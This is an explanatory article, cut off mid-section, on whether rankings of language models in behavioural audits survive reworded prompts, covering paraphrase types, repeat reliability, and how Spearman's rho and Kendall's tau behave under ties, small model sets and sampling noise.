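# Do model rankings survive reworded prompts? Rank correlation as evidence in behavioural audits of language models

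## How do auditors test whether a result depends on the wording of the prompt?

A behavioural audit of a language model estimates how often the model shows a given behaviour, such as flattering a user, refusing a harmless request or giving dangerous advice. It produces a rate for each model, which people use to compare models or to see whether a round of training made the behaviour more common. A capability benchmark measures how well a model can do a task and normally has correct answers to score against, which an audit may lack.

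Each rate comes from particular prompts, and different wording might have changed the rate or the order of the models. Auditors check this by rewording the prompts, running the audit again and comparing the results. To compare rankings, they often use Spearman's ρ, a correlation between ranks that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

### From a prompt to a ranking

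An item is a scenario, question or request that the auditor puts to every model as a test case. The auditor inserts each item into a template, which has a fixed wording and layout. Suppose the audit tests for flattery and the item is a weak poem. One template might read "Here is a poem I wrote. What do you think of it?", followed by the poem. Another might read "I wrote the poem below. What is your opinion of it?", followed by the same poem. The two prompts seem to make the same request.

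Auditors usually run each prompt several times, because language models generate text by random sampling and the same prompt can produce flattery on one run and honest criticism on the next. A judge, normally another language model, scores each response against a description of the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the share of scored responses that pass a cutoff the auditor sets on the judge's scale, and auditors rank the models by this rate.

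*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that automates the whole sequence. One model drafts the scenarios, another plays the user, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. To compare 16 models on four behaviours, the researchers generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and counted every conversation that scored 7 or more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a larger test of how training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. It has 3,202 items, takes ten responses to each free-form prompt and uses two judges from different model families. Unlike in *Bloom*, lower scores mean stronger cases of the behaviour, with 0 the strongest, and scores below 30 count.

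Auditors need to choose the denominator as carefully as the cutoff. EMERGE counts refusals on items that ask for dangerous content, because refusing is good behaviour there. Domingues and colleagues drop refusals on hallucination items, since a refusal leaves nothing to check. A rewording that only made a model refuse more often would therefore lower its rate for dangerous content, while its hallucination rate would be based on fewer answers.

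The unit of counting can change how models rank even when the prompts stay the same. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. They took four responses to each of 285 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31.05% of responses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 14.12%. But the share of prompts on which at least one of the four responses did so was 34.74% for Sol and 35.79% for DeepSeek, which reverses their order. An auditor therefore has to define the rate before testing whether it depends on wording.

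### Four changes that go by one name

Researchers use "paraphrase" and "prompt variation" for at least four kinds of change. In the flattery audit, the auditor could swap words or rearrange the sentence, as above. She could change the format, either by altering the question's layout or by asking for a mark out of ten instead of an opinion. She could change the framing, for instance by asking the model to suppose that a stranger wrote the poem. Or she could keep the user's message the same and add a system prompt (the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation) telling the model to be brief. Only the first kind of change comes with a clear claim that the request still means the same thing.

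A single average for all paraphrases can hide large differences between the effects of changing words and changing syntax. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the two separately on capability benchmarks with 23 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average. Rearranging sentences, for example by turning active into passive, lowered it by 1.64 points.

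Changing a prompt's layout also keeps its meaning, but it isn't rewording. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. Changing the answer format needs more care, because the format limits how a model can reply. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, an audit of false refusals (refusals of safe requests), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used nine "prompt paraphrases". These combine three phrasings, such as "Label this text as...", with three answer formats that range from a free explanation to a forced choice between options. Telling a model to pick one of two options pressures it not to refuse, and refusal is what the audit measures. The spread of refusal rates across the nine templates is therefore a poor guide to the effect of phrasing alone, though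 the paper does state openly that the templates vary both phrasing and answer format.

Changing a prompt's framing changes the situation it describes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that labelling harmful requests a "hypothetical situation" raised one small model's compliance by 30.1 percentage points. This may not be fragility, since a person might also reasonably answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with decisions such as which crop variety to plant, and explicitly treats the added detail as a change to the structure of the task.

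System prompts raise the same difficulty, but it is easier to miss. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested models under system prompts that they call "semantically aligned", including instructions to be cautious and verify, to be concise, and to output only the letter of the chosen option. The label is fair for their purpose because they measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the right option does not depend on the tone of the answer. In an audit of reckless advice, however, an instruction to be cautious would directly address the behaviour being measured.

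Some tests change several features of the prompt at once. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) has models play participants in psychology experiments and rewrites the prompt twice while keeping its information. One rewrite replaces "You are participating" with "Imagine you are a person", turns a bulleted list into running text and rewords the instructions. Because it makes these edits together, auditors can't tell which one caused a change in score.

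Stability under one kind of prompt change is weak evidence of stability under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on its own moral arguments, reversing the order of two options flipped its verdict in 6.6% of hard cases, down from 14.3%, but its acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Plain rephrasing can also alter results more than asking for a ranked choice does. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), Qwen3-30B's results on a rephrased question correlated with its results on the original at ρ = 0.715, compared with 0.783 for one version that asked for a ranked choice.

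### Running the test

Auditors first need paraphrases, which they can write by hand or generate with a language model. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gives ten models the prompt "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." and counts how many of ten features differ from those of Earth animals. Much like an audit, it measures a tendency and has no correct answers. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five rewordings by hand, varying the verb, the word for the creature and the word for the planet. Kostić and colleagues had a model write their paraphrases and required it to list every word it replaced, which lets readers check the edits.

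Somebody then has to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, because even a small change in wording can alter it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested moral scenarios that had been deliberately altered in this way. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him. In another, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the purchase was changed to food for their children, the average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.7 to 3.81. The experiment asked for moral ratings, not judgments of whether two versions meant the same thing, but it is still a reason to be wary of leaving the check to a language model alone. Li and colleagues used two judge models, which together rejected 23 of 285 rewrites, and then read a sample of 50 themselves.

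An example from Kostić and colleagues shows how an automatic rewrite can go wrong. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, that option becomes "Ladder of necessities" and "Homeostatic regulation" becomes "Equilibrium regulation", although the rewriting model was instructed to preserve technical terms. A student who knew Maslow's theory might well hesitate over the new version, so some of the 7.72-point drop probably reflects damaged questions rather than the models' sensitivity to wording, though it is hard to say how much.

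Once the paraphrases are ready, the auditor runs the same items under each template, keeping the models, settings and number of responses the same. If the items also change, they may account for any difference in results between templates. Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee a change of exactly one word between test cases. They offer a fixed-prompt mode for single-turn tests that need identical prompts across models.

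The easiest step to leave out is running the original template a second time. Sampled responses differ from run to run, so the auditor needs to know how much two runs of the same prompt disagree. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which ranks 105 models by how unusual their one-word answers are, gives an idea of the scale. When it split the question categories into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at a median of 0.87, with no prompt reworded. A standard correction for each half being shorter than the full test raises this to 0.93. On a test as short as one of those halves, a ρ of 0.87 between two templates would not be evidence that the wording changed the ranking.

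Gupta and colleagues found that scores vary little between repeats for scenarios that almost always or almost never draw out the behaviour, but vary widely for scenarios in between. A model that shows the behaviour at a middling rate may therefore need more repeats than one with a rate near zero.

A fair comparison uses equal numbers of runs for repeats of one prompt and for rewordings of it. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), which tests models that grade research articles, compares the average over ten runs of one prompt with the average over ten rewordings. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how framing sways decisions, instead uses the share of answers that flip under paraphrase as the noise level. It finds that retelling a case in value-laden language flips answers more often than paraphrase does, by 0.213 on average,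 but that more vivid narration does not. This baseline suits a study of framing, but it assumes that paraphrase has no effect of its own, which an auditor testing wording cannot assume.

Only then does the auditor compare results, first the rates model by model and then the rankings.

### Choices that limit the conclusion

Results from hand-picked templates apply only to those templates. To generalize to untested wordings, an auditor needs a defined set of rewordings and a way to sample from it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses such a set, sorting edits by type (vocabulary, syntax, word form and so on) and applying them to prompts for 120 tasks. Random sampling also reduces the number of prompts to run. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues combined their nine templates with 15 personas (descriptions of who is supposed to be answering),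 which makes 135 combinations. Instead of running them all, they made ten variations of each text using randomly drawn combinations. Each text was paired with only some of the templates, so comparisons between templates depend on the draw having given each template a similar mix of texts.

The number of templates an auditor tries can affect the conclusion. In AlienBench, ρ between the original prompt and each of five rewordings was 0.88, 0.97, 0.87, 0.81 and 0.66. An auditor who tried only one rewording could have reported that the ranking was almost unchanged (0.97) or that it was unstable (0.66). The original and its five rewordings give 15 pairs to compare, but these pairs are not independent, because each wording appears in five of them.

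When one language model writes all the paraphrases, its style affects the whole set, so using several models would probably give a wider range of wordings. Results could also be biased if the paraphrasing model is itself under test, because a model might score better on its own phrasing. Llama-3.3-70B had both roles in the study by Kostić and colleagues, but its results show no sign of this. It lost 9.3 points on the synonym version of MMLU, about as much as other models with similar original scores.

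Finally, the evidence is stronger if the auditor fixed the templates and the standard of success before seeing results, because with enough rewordings to choose from, somebody can nearly always find a pair that agrees. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a strict example, the hypotheses, prompt frames and analyses were written down before any model ran, and annotators who saw no model output decided which test cases to keep. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen also fixed their criteria beforehand, counting two wordings as stable if ρ was at least 0.9 and the models' scores differed by no more than 1 point on average, on the ten-point scale. One of the 15 pairs passed. They tested each pair twice, and 23 of the 30 comparisons would have passed if they had required only more agreement than chance would produce.

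### Order, direction and size

Auditors can test whether rewording a prompt changes the order of all the models, the direction of a single difference, or the size of a rate. A single difference might be that one model flatters more than another, or that a model flatters more after training than before. The size of a rate matters to someone who wants to know how often users will encounter the behaviour. Each of these results needs its own test, so Kostić and colleagues ran separate ones for the change in each model's score, the shift in scores across all models, and the agreement between rankings.

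The AlienBench scores show how much the three can differ. Five of the ten models are proprietary and five are open-weight, so anyone can download the latter. The group averages and the score changes for rewordings C, D and E below are calculated from each model's published score.

| Wording | Proprietary models, average | Open-weight models, average | Average change in a model's score from the original | ρ with the original |
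|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.45 | 4.75 | – | – |
| A: "Picture an organism..." | 5.46 | 7.49 | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| B: "Describe, in detail, a creature..." | 3.55 | 5.02 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| C: "Imagine a living being that evolved..." | 4.78 | 6.22 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| D: "Think of a creature..." | 3.67 | 5.43 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| E: "Envision a creature..." | 3.85 | 4.83 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Rewording A raised every model's score, by more than two points on average, but kept the ranking fairly stable. Rewording E changed the scores little but changed the ranking most. The open-weight group scored between 1.0 and 2.0 points higher than the proprietary group under all six wordings. A claim that these open-weight models depart further from Earth animals than these proprietary ones would therefore pass this test, but a published ranking of the ten models would not, at least by the standard that Oppenlaender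 and Silvennoinen set.

The jump under rewording A may be partly a response to a different question, because "organism" is broader than "creature" and includes plants and fungi. Some of the changes in rank are also bound to be noise, since each rewording had ten responses per model against thirty for the original, and the original was not rerun. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 3.20 under the original wording, but Gemini scored higher under C, D and E, by 0.57, 0.13 and 0.20 points. If responses vary as much under the rewordings as under the original, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.57 points, so none of the three reversals is good evidence on its own that the wording changed which model scores higher.

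## What does a Spearman correlation between two templates tell us?

Spearman's ρ summarizes how far models move in a ranking when the auditor changes the template. The meaning of a given value depends mostly on how many models the auditor ranked and how much their rates would vary even with the same wording.

### Calculating ρ and τ

When no two models tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose an auditor measures how often five models flatter users under two templates, with these invented results:

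| Model | Rate, template 1 | Rate, template 2 | Rank, template 1 | Rank, template 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 57% | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 48% | 44% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 35% | 60% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 20% | 22% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 9% | 8% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The calculation uses only the ranks. Model C leads A by 3 percentage points under template 2, but ρ would still be 0.70 if C's rate were 95%. Squaring weights larger moves more heavily, so C's move of two places contributes 4 of the total of 6.

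Kendall's τ compares the models in pairs. Five models make ten pairs. Template 2 reverses two of them (A–C and B–C) and keeps eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is 20% here. *Signal and Noise* (2025) checks whether experiments on small models rank training datasets in the same order as experiments on large ones, and reports the share of pairs that agree instead of τ because readers can interpret that share directly.

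A τ of 0.9 usually indicates stronger agreement than a ρ of 0.9. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilistic decisions are consistent with one another, compares a short and a long version of its test on 21 models. The two rankings have a ρ of 0.983 but a τ of 0.914, which means they order about nine of the 210 pairs of models differently.

### When models tie

Audits of rare behaviours produce many ties, because several models may never show the behaviour. If two models have true rates of 0.2% and 0.5% and the auditor takes 100 responses from each, both will score zero about half the time. Tied models each get the average of the places they fill. If five of eight models score zero, they fill places four to eight, so each gets rank 6.

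The formula above gives wrong values when models tie, and the error can be large. Suppose that only model A of eight shows the behaviour under template 1, and only model B does under template 2. The other seven models tie at rank 5 under each template, so Σd² is 32 and the formula gives a ρ of 0.62. That suggests moderate agreement, although the templates disagree about which model shows the behaviour. The correct ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is −0.14 here. If every model scores zero under one template, the ranks for that template don't vary and ρ is undefined.

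Kendall's τ also has more than one version. The original counts tied pairs in the denominator, so when there are ties, τ can't reach 1 even if the two rankings are identical. A later version, τ-b, adjusts for this. Auditors should say which version they used.

Ties can also make a test look more sensitive than it is. On one dimension of *JevBench*, ρ between the short and long versions fell to 0.84 only because most models tied at the maximum score of 100. In an audit, many models may instead tie at zero, and one stray response can then move a model past several others. Readers need to know how many models scored zero to interpret a low ρ.

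### More than two templates

With several templates, an auditor can calculate ρ for every pair and take the mean. Some auditors report Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the sum of each model's ranks across all the templates. When the templates agree, these totals range from very low for the top-ranked model to very high for the bottom-ranked one, and when the rankings are unrelated, the totals are close together. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the formula as W = 12Σ(t − t̄)²/(m²(n³ − n)), where t is a model's total, t̄ is the mean total, m is the number of rankings and n is the number of models.

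Without ties, Kendall's W and the mean pairwise ρ contain the same information, because the mean ρ equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of templates. But the mean ρ is easier to compare across audits, because the W for a given mean ρ depends on m. A mean ρ of 0.80 corresponds to a W of 0.90 with two templates and 0.83 with six. Two unrelated rankings, with a ρ of 0, have a W of 0.50, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate agreement.

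Either average can hide one bad template. Suppose five of six templates give the same ranking and the sixth gives an unrelated one. Ten of the 15 pairs then have a ρ of 1 and five have a ρ of 0, for a mean of 0.67. The mean would be the same if every pair had a ρ of 0.67, with no single template responsible. Reporting the lowest ρ next to the mean separates the two cases. AlienBench's five rewordings, for example, have a mean ρ of 0.84 with the original and a lowest ρ of 0.66.

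### Small sets of models

With few models, ρ can take only a few values, and the smallest possible change of order moves it a long way.

| Models | Possible orders | ρ after one swap of neighbours | Random orders that reach this ρ or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.80 | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| 5 | 120 | 0.90 | 5 of 120 (4%) |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.976 | 8 of 40,320 (0.02%) |

If two templates' rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models, ρ is 0.80 with four models and 0.976 with eight (a value that Domingues and colleagues also report for EMERGE). A fixed threshold for "good agreement" therefore doesn't make sense across audits with different numbers of models. A threshold of 0.95, for instance, would require identical rankings with five models but allow a swap of neighbours with eight.

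Even a perfect match between two rankings is weak evidence when there are only a few models. Two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24, and two unrelated rankings of five models reach a ρ of 0.90 or more equally often. An auditor who tests four models under several templates and on several behaviours should expect to find a ρ of 1 somewhere by chance.

Ranking more models narrows the range of correlations that chance can produce, though slowly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, cites earlier advice to use at least ten models and uses 15. It puts the standard error of ρ for 15 models at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The same formula, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.38 for eight models. The study concludes that 15 models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from little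 or none. An auditor comparing prompt wordings usually needs a finer distinction, because she expects the rankings to be related and wants to know whether they differ at all.

### What a high value can hide

The next table shows what happens to ρ and τ when eight models change places in different ways.

| Change between templates | Σd² | ρ | Pairs reversed, of 28 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap | 2 | 0.976 | 1 | 0.929 |
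| Fourth to sixth reverse their order | 8 | 0.905 | 3 | 0.786 |
| Every model swaps with a neighbour (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 8 | 0.905 | 4 | 0.714 |
| Third to sixth reverse their order | 20 | 0.762 | 6 | 0.571 |
| First falls to fifth, second to fifth each move up one | 20 | 0.762 | 4 | 0.714 |

If people use the audit to find the model that flatters most, the swap in the first row changes the answer, even though ρ is still 0.976. A swap between the last two models would give the same ρ but matter to almost no one. In the third row every model changes rank, and ρ is still above 0.9. The last two rows both have a ρ of 0.762, although in one the middle-ranked models are reordered and in the other the top model drops to fifth. Fewer than one in 40 random orders would reach that value, so both rows would also pass a conventional test of statistical significance.

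Real leaderboards behave the same way. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-marked the work of 30 coding agents with stricter tests. They changed the tests rather than the prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. With a small set of extra tests from an earlier tool, 24 of the 30 agents changed place, typically by about two places, yet ρ between the old and new leaderboards was 0.98. With their own, much harsher tests, all 30 changed place and the leader fell to fifth, yet ρ was still 0.82.

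The choice of models also affects ρ. Suppose four models reverse their order completely between two templates, giving a ρ of −1. If the auditor adds two models that always score higher than these four and two that always score lower, ρ rises to 0.762, as in the fourth row of the table. With four added at each end it is 0.930, and with eight it is 0.985, even though the original four are still reversed. ρ rises because each added model keeps its place under any wording, which adds pairs of models that both templates rank in the same order.

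*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) tested for this effect in a comparison of 75 search systems. An earlier study had reported a τ of 0.89 between the ranking based on human judgments and the one based on a language model's judgments. Without the 15 weakest systems, τ fell to 0.84, which raised the share of reversed pairs from 5.5% to 8%. A narrow range can lower agreement much further. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted prices for AI services, one benchmark's raw accuracy correlated with estimated capability at only 0.21 among models of similar ability.

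It is legitimate to include a wide range of models, though, if the claim is that an audit separates models that flatter constantly from models that rarely do. The set ought to include both, and the persuasion study chose its 15 models partly for their spread. If the claim concerns the few models that a company might deploy, the auditor should rank those separately and report ρ for that ranking. She should also pick that group before looking at the results. Models that score highest under one template probably had some luck there and will tend to rank lower under the next, so choosing the top scorers afterwards makes the templates look less consistent than they are.

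### A stable ranking with an unstable first place

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, found high correlations between rankings even though the top-ranked prompt kept changing. They ranked prompts rather than models. For each of three small models, they wrote 20 prompts for the same task and ranked them by accuracy. They then repeated the ranking on five random samples of questions, giving ten pairs of rankings to compare. The wording of each prompt stayed fixed and the models answered without random sampling, so any change in the ranking came from the choice of questions.

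With 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the prompt rankings for the model Phi-3-mini had an average ρ of 0.906 and an average τ of 0.769. But only two of the ten pairs of rankings had the same prompt in first place, and three different prompts won at least once. More data did not always make the winner more consistent. For Mistral-7B, going from 100 problems to 200 raised ρ from 0.813 to 0.876, but the share of pairs with the same winner fell from 60% to 20%. These shares are rough because there are only ten overlapping pairs, though the general pattern holds across most of the 18 combinations of model, task and sample size.

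Du and colleagues attribute the instability to prompts with similar accuracy. The samples were enough to reliably separate bad prompts from good ones, which produced a high ρ, but the order of the good ones was close to random. Models may well differ from one another more than 20 prompts for the same task do, so we can't use the 20% figure to estimate how often the first-placed model in an audit would change. But where the leading models have similar rates, first place can change even when ρ is high.

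*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, ranked 12 models on its benchmark and again on forecasts of real changes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.92. The same five models led both, but Sonnet dropped from second to fifth. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes all scored between −1.18 and −0.98, so their order there means little.

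### How noise lowers ρ

Chance alone is less likely to reorder two models with different true rates when there are more responses. Suppose two models have true flattery rates of 30% and 33%, and each run takes 200 independent responses from each. Two runs of the same template will put them in opposite orders about 38% of the time. With 2,000 responses from each, the figure is about 4%. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the more general result that as two benchmarks of equal size grow, the disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the closest pair of models. If two models have exactly the same true rate, collecting more data will not settle their order.

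An audit with too few items will produce a low ρ between templates even if wording has no effect. The auditor has to compare ρ with the repeat reliability, which is how closely the rankings from two runs of the same template agree. If she has only one run, she can estimate the repeat reliability by splitting the items into two random halves, correlating the rankings from each, and correcting for each half having fewer items.

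The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves and R is the estimated reliability of the full test. For the halves of *The One-Word Census*, which has 96 categories, r was 0.87, so R = 1.74/1.87 = 0.93. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which a test K times as long has a reliability of KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). A census with 24 categories would then have a reliability of only 0.77. Reaching 0.95 would take about 136 categories, and reaching 0.99 about 710. These figures are estimates, because both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026).

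Even with a reliability of 0.93 across 105 models, adjacent ranks aren't meaningfully ordered, according to the census, because the confidence intervals overlap broadly. The 0.93 is also partly due to a few lightly trained models that score far above the rest. Reliability would probably be lower among the major companies' assistants alone, for the same reason that dropping the weakest search systems lowered τ.

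The correlation between halves also depends on what the auditor splits. The census used one wording per category and put different categories in each half, so its 0.87 partly reflects which categories happened to land in each half. Two templates that share the same items don't have this source of disagreement, and a plain rerun would probably agree more closely than the two halves did. For a wording test on fixed items, it is better to keep every item and split the repeated responses to it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, keeps the questions the same and divides each model's repeated trials into random halves. The halves correlated at an average of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and 0.50 on HLE, an even harder one.

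An auditor with a much larger pool of results can skip the formula. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that finds existing test questions for a given skill, draws two random samples of the relevant size from a full test set, ranks the models on each and calculates τ between the two rankings. Repeating this shows how much agreement a test of that size can produce when only the sample changes.

### The highest ρ to expect

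Noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between them. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities under the two templates, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁ × R₂), as *The Illusion of Robustness* sets out. If wording has no effect on the order, the true correlation is 1 and the auditor should expect a correlation of about √(R₁ × R₂). When both reliabilities are 0.93, the expected correlation is also 0.93, so an observed ρ of 0.92 is about what noise alone would produce.

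Many papers give a higher "noise ceiling" of √R, which is 0.96 for a reliability of 0.93. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses this version to assess predictions of which problems a model will improve on with further training. It is correct there because only the outcome is noisy, not the prediction. An auditor who used it to compare two templates would expect too high a correlation and attribute ordinary noise to the wording.

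The survey study shows the difference in practice. It split its human respondents into random halves and ranked survey questions by how far people of different ideologies disagreed on them. The two halves' rankings correlated at only 0.35. A language model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This can happen because the predictions contain no sampling noise of their own.

An auditor can also reverse the calculation, dividing the observed ρ by √(R₁ × R₂) to estimate its value without noise. A second version of *The One-Word Census* dropped the instruction to answer in one word, and its ranking correlated with the original at 0.58. Even if the new ranking's reliability were only 0.70, the corrected value would be 0.58/√(0.93 × 0.70) = 0.72. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the second version also added 41 categories of brands, which may account for some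 of it.

This correction is risky when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two rankings are independent. When the same judge misreads the same model under both templates, the shared error raises ρ and makes the rankings look too similar.

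### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test compares the observed ρ with the values that chance would produce. Usually, the auditor keeps one ranking fixed, shuffles the other thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled ρ is at least as high as the observed one. *RehearsalBench* used 10,000 shuffles and got a p-value of 0.0002 for its ρ of 0.92. With four models, even perfect agreement can't bring the p-value below 1/24, or 0.042.

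This test only rules out the idea that the two rankings are unrelated, which few people would believe about two phrasings of one question. The ρ of 0.58 in the census had a p-value below 0.001, although the rankings had clearly shifted. To test whether wording matters, the auditor can instead pool the responses from both templates for each model and item, deal them back at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the rates and ρ. Repeating this thousands of times gives the values of ρ to expect if the template made no difference, and an observed ρ below nearly all of them is evidence that it did. The census uses a similar shuffle to compare two models, swapping their labels at random within each category, and found that the gap of 0.57 bits between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on its scale of unusualness was very unlikely to arise by chance.

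A bootstrap interval shows how much ρ depends on the particular items. The auditor draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. She then recalculates both rankings and ρ, repeats the whole process perhaps 2,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the ρ values. Every model and both templates should use the same draw each time, so that an unusually provocative item affects them all together.

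For *RehearsalBench*, the interval around the observed ρ of 0.92 runs from 0.50 to 0.92. It would probably be wider if it included uncertainty in the benchmark scores, which the researchers held fixed. The observed value is at the top of the range, probably because each redraw adds noise to scores that are already noisy, and noise lowers ρ. Without two items, both about changes at US banks, ρ falls to 0.73. Where several items came from the same study, the researchers redrew them together. An auditor who wrote five variants of each scenario should likewise redraw whole scenarios rather than single variants, or the interval will be too narrow.

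The same redraws can show which pairs of models the data separate. In *JevBench*, bootstrapping the difference between two models on the same cases separates 172 of the 210 pairs on the short test, while checking whether the models' individual intervals overlap separates only 153. The paired bootstrap still leaves 38 pairs unresolved, even though the short test's ranking correlates with the longer version's at 0.983. Redrawing items measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. To find out how ρ would change with other models or rewordings, the auditor has to test more of them.

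## How can a ranking stay the same while every rate changes?

Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the models, so a new template can raise every model's rate several-fold without lowering ρ. Any increasing transformation leaves ρ unchanged, meaning one that always gives a larger output for a larger input, such as doubling, squaring or taking the logarithm of positive numbers. If the same increasing transformation applies to every model's rate, the models keep their ranks and ρ between the old and new rates is 1. Kendall's τ is also 1, because no pair of models changes order.

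When ρ is exactly 1 and no models tie, the models rank in the same order under both templates, but their rates and the gaps between them can change in any way that preserves that order. The invented rates below give a ρ of 1 between any two of the three templates.

| Model | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.4% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 19.1% | 13% |
| 3 | 10% | 33.2% | 14% |
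| 4 | 20% | 52.8% | 15% |
| 5 | 40% | 74.9% | 16% |
| Average | 15.4% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Template B raises every rate. Template C raises three rates, lowers two and leaves all five models within 4 percentage points of one another. If the audit's main finding under template A was that some models flatter far more than others, that finding almost disappears under template C, and a reader who saw only ρ and the average rate would not notice.

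### Splitting a template's effect in two

It helps to divide a template's effect into a common shift, which is the same for every model, and a model-specific shift. We can't sensibly measure these in percentage points, because no template can add 65 points to a rate of 40% or take 5 points away from a rate of 2%. Statisticians usually work with log-odds instead. The odds are the number of responses that show the behaviour divided by the number that don't, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. The model is then:

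logit(p) = model's tendency + common shift + model-specific shift

If template A is the reference, a model's tendency is its log-odds under A, and both shifts are zero there. Under any other template, the common shift is the average change in log-odds from A across the models in the test, and each model-specific shift is the rest of that model's change. The common shift therefore depends on which models the auditor included, but the difference between two models' model-specific shifts does not.

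Template B in the table is a pure common shift of 1.5 in log-odds, which multiplies every model's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.48. Model 3's rate rises from 10% (odds of 0.111) to 33.2% (odds of 0.498).

A common shift can still change most of what people want to learn from the rates. From template A to template B, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grows from 38 to 66.5 points, but their ratio falls from 20 to about 9. Whether the rewording made the models look more different or more alike therefore depends on whether a reader subtracts the rates or divides them. A company that accepts only models with a rate below 15% would approve three models under template A and one under template B.

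The shift is the same for every model only in log-odds. In percentage points, template B adds 6.4 to the lowest model's rate and 34.9 to the highest's. As a ratio, it multiplies the lowest rate by 4.2 and the highest by 1.9. Whether a rewording affects all models equally therefore depends on the scale, and using log-odds is a convention. Reversals do not depend on this choice, because two models that change places in log-odds also change places on any other increasing scale, including percentage points.

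Template C has a common shift of only 0.34, but its model-specific shifts range from +1.55 for model 1 to −1.60 for model 5. A ρ of 1 therefore does not prove that the models responded to the new wording in the same way.

### A shift that left the order alone

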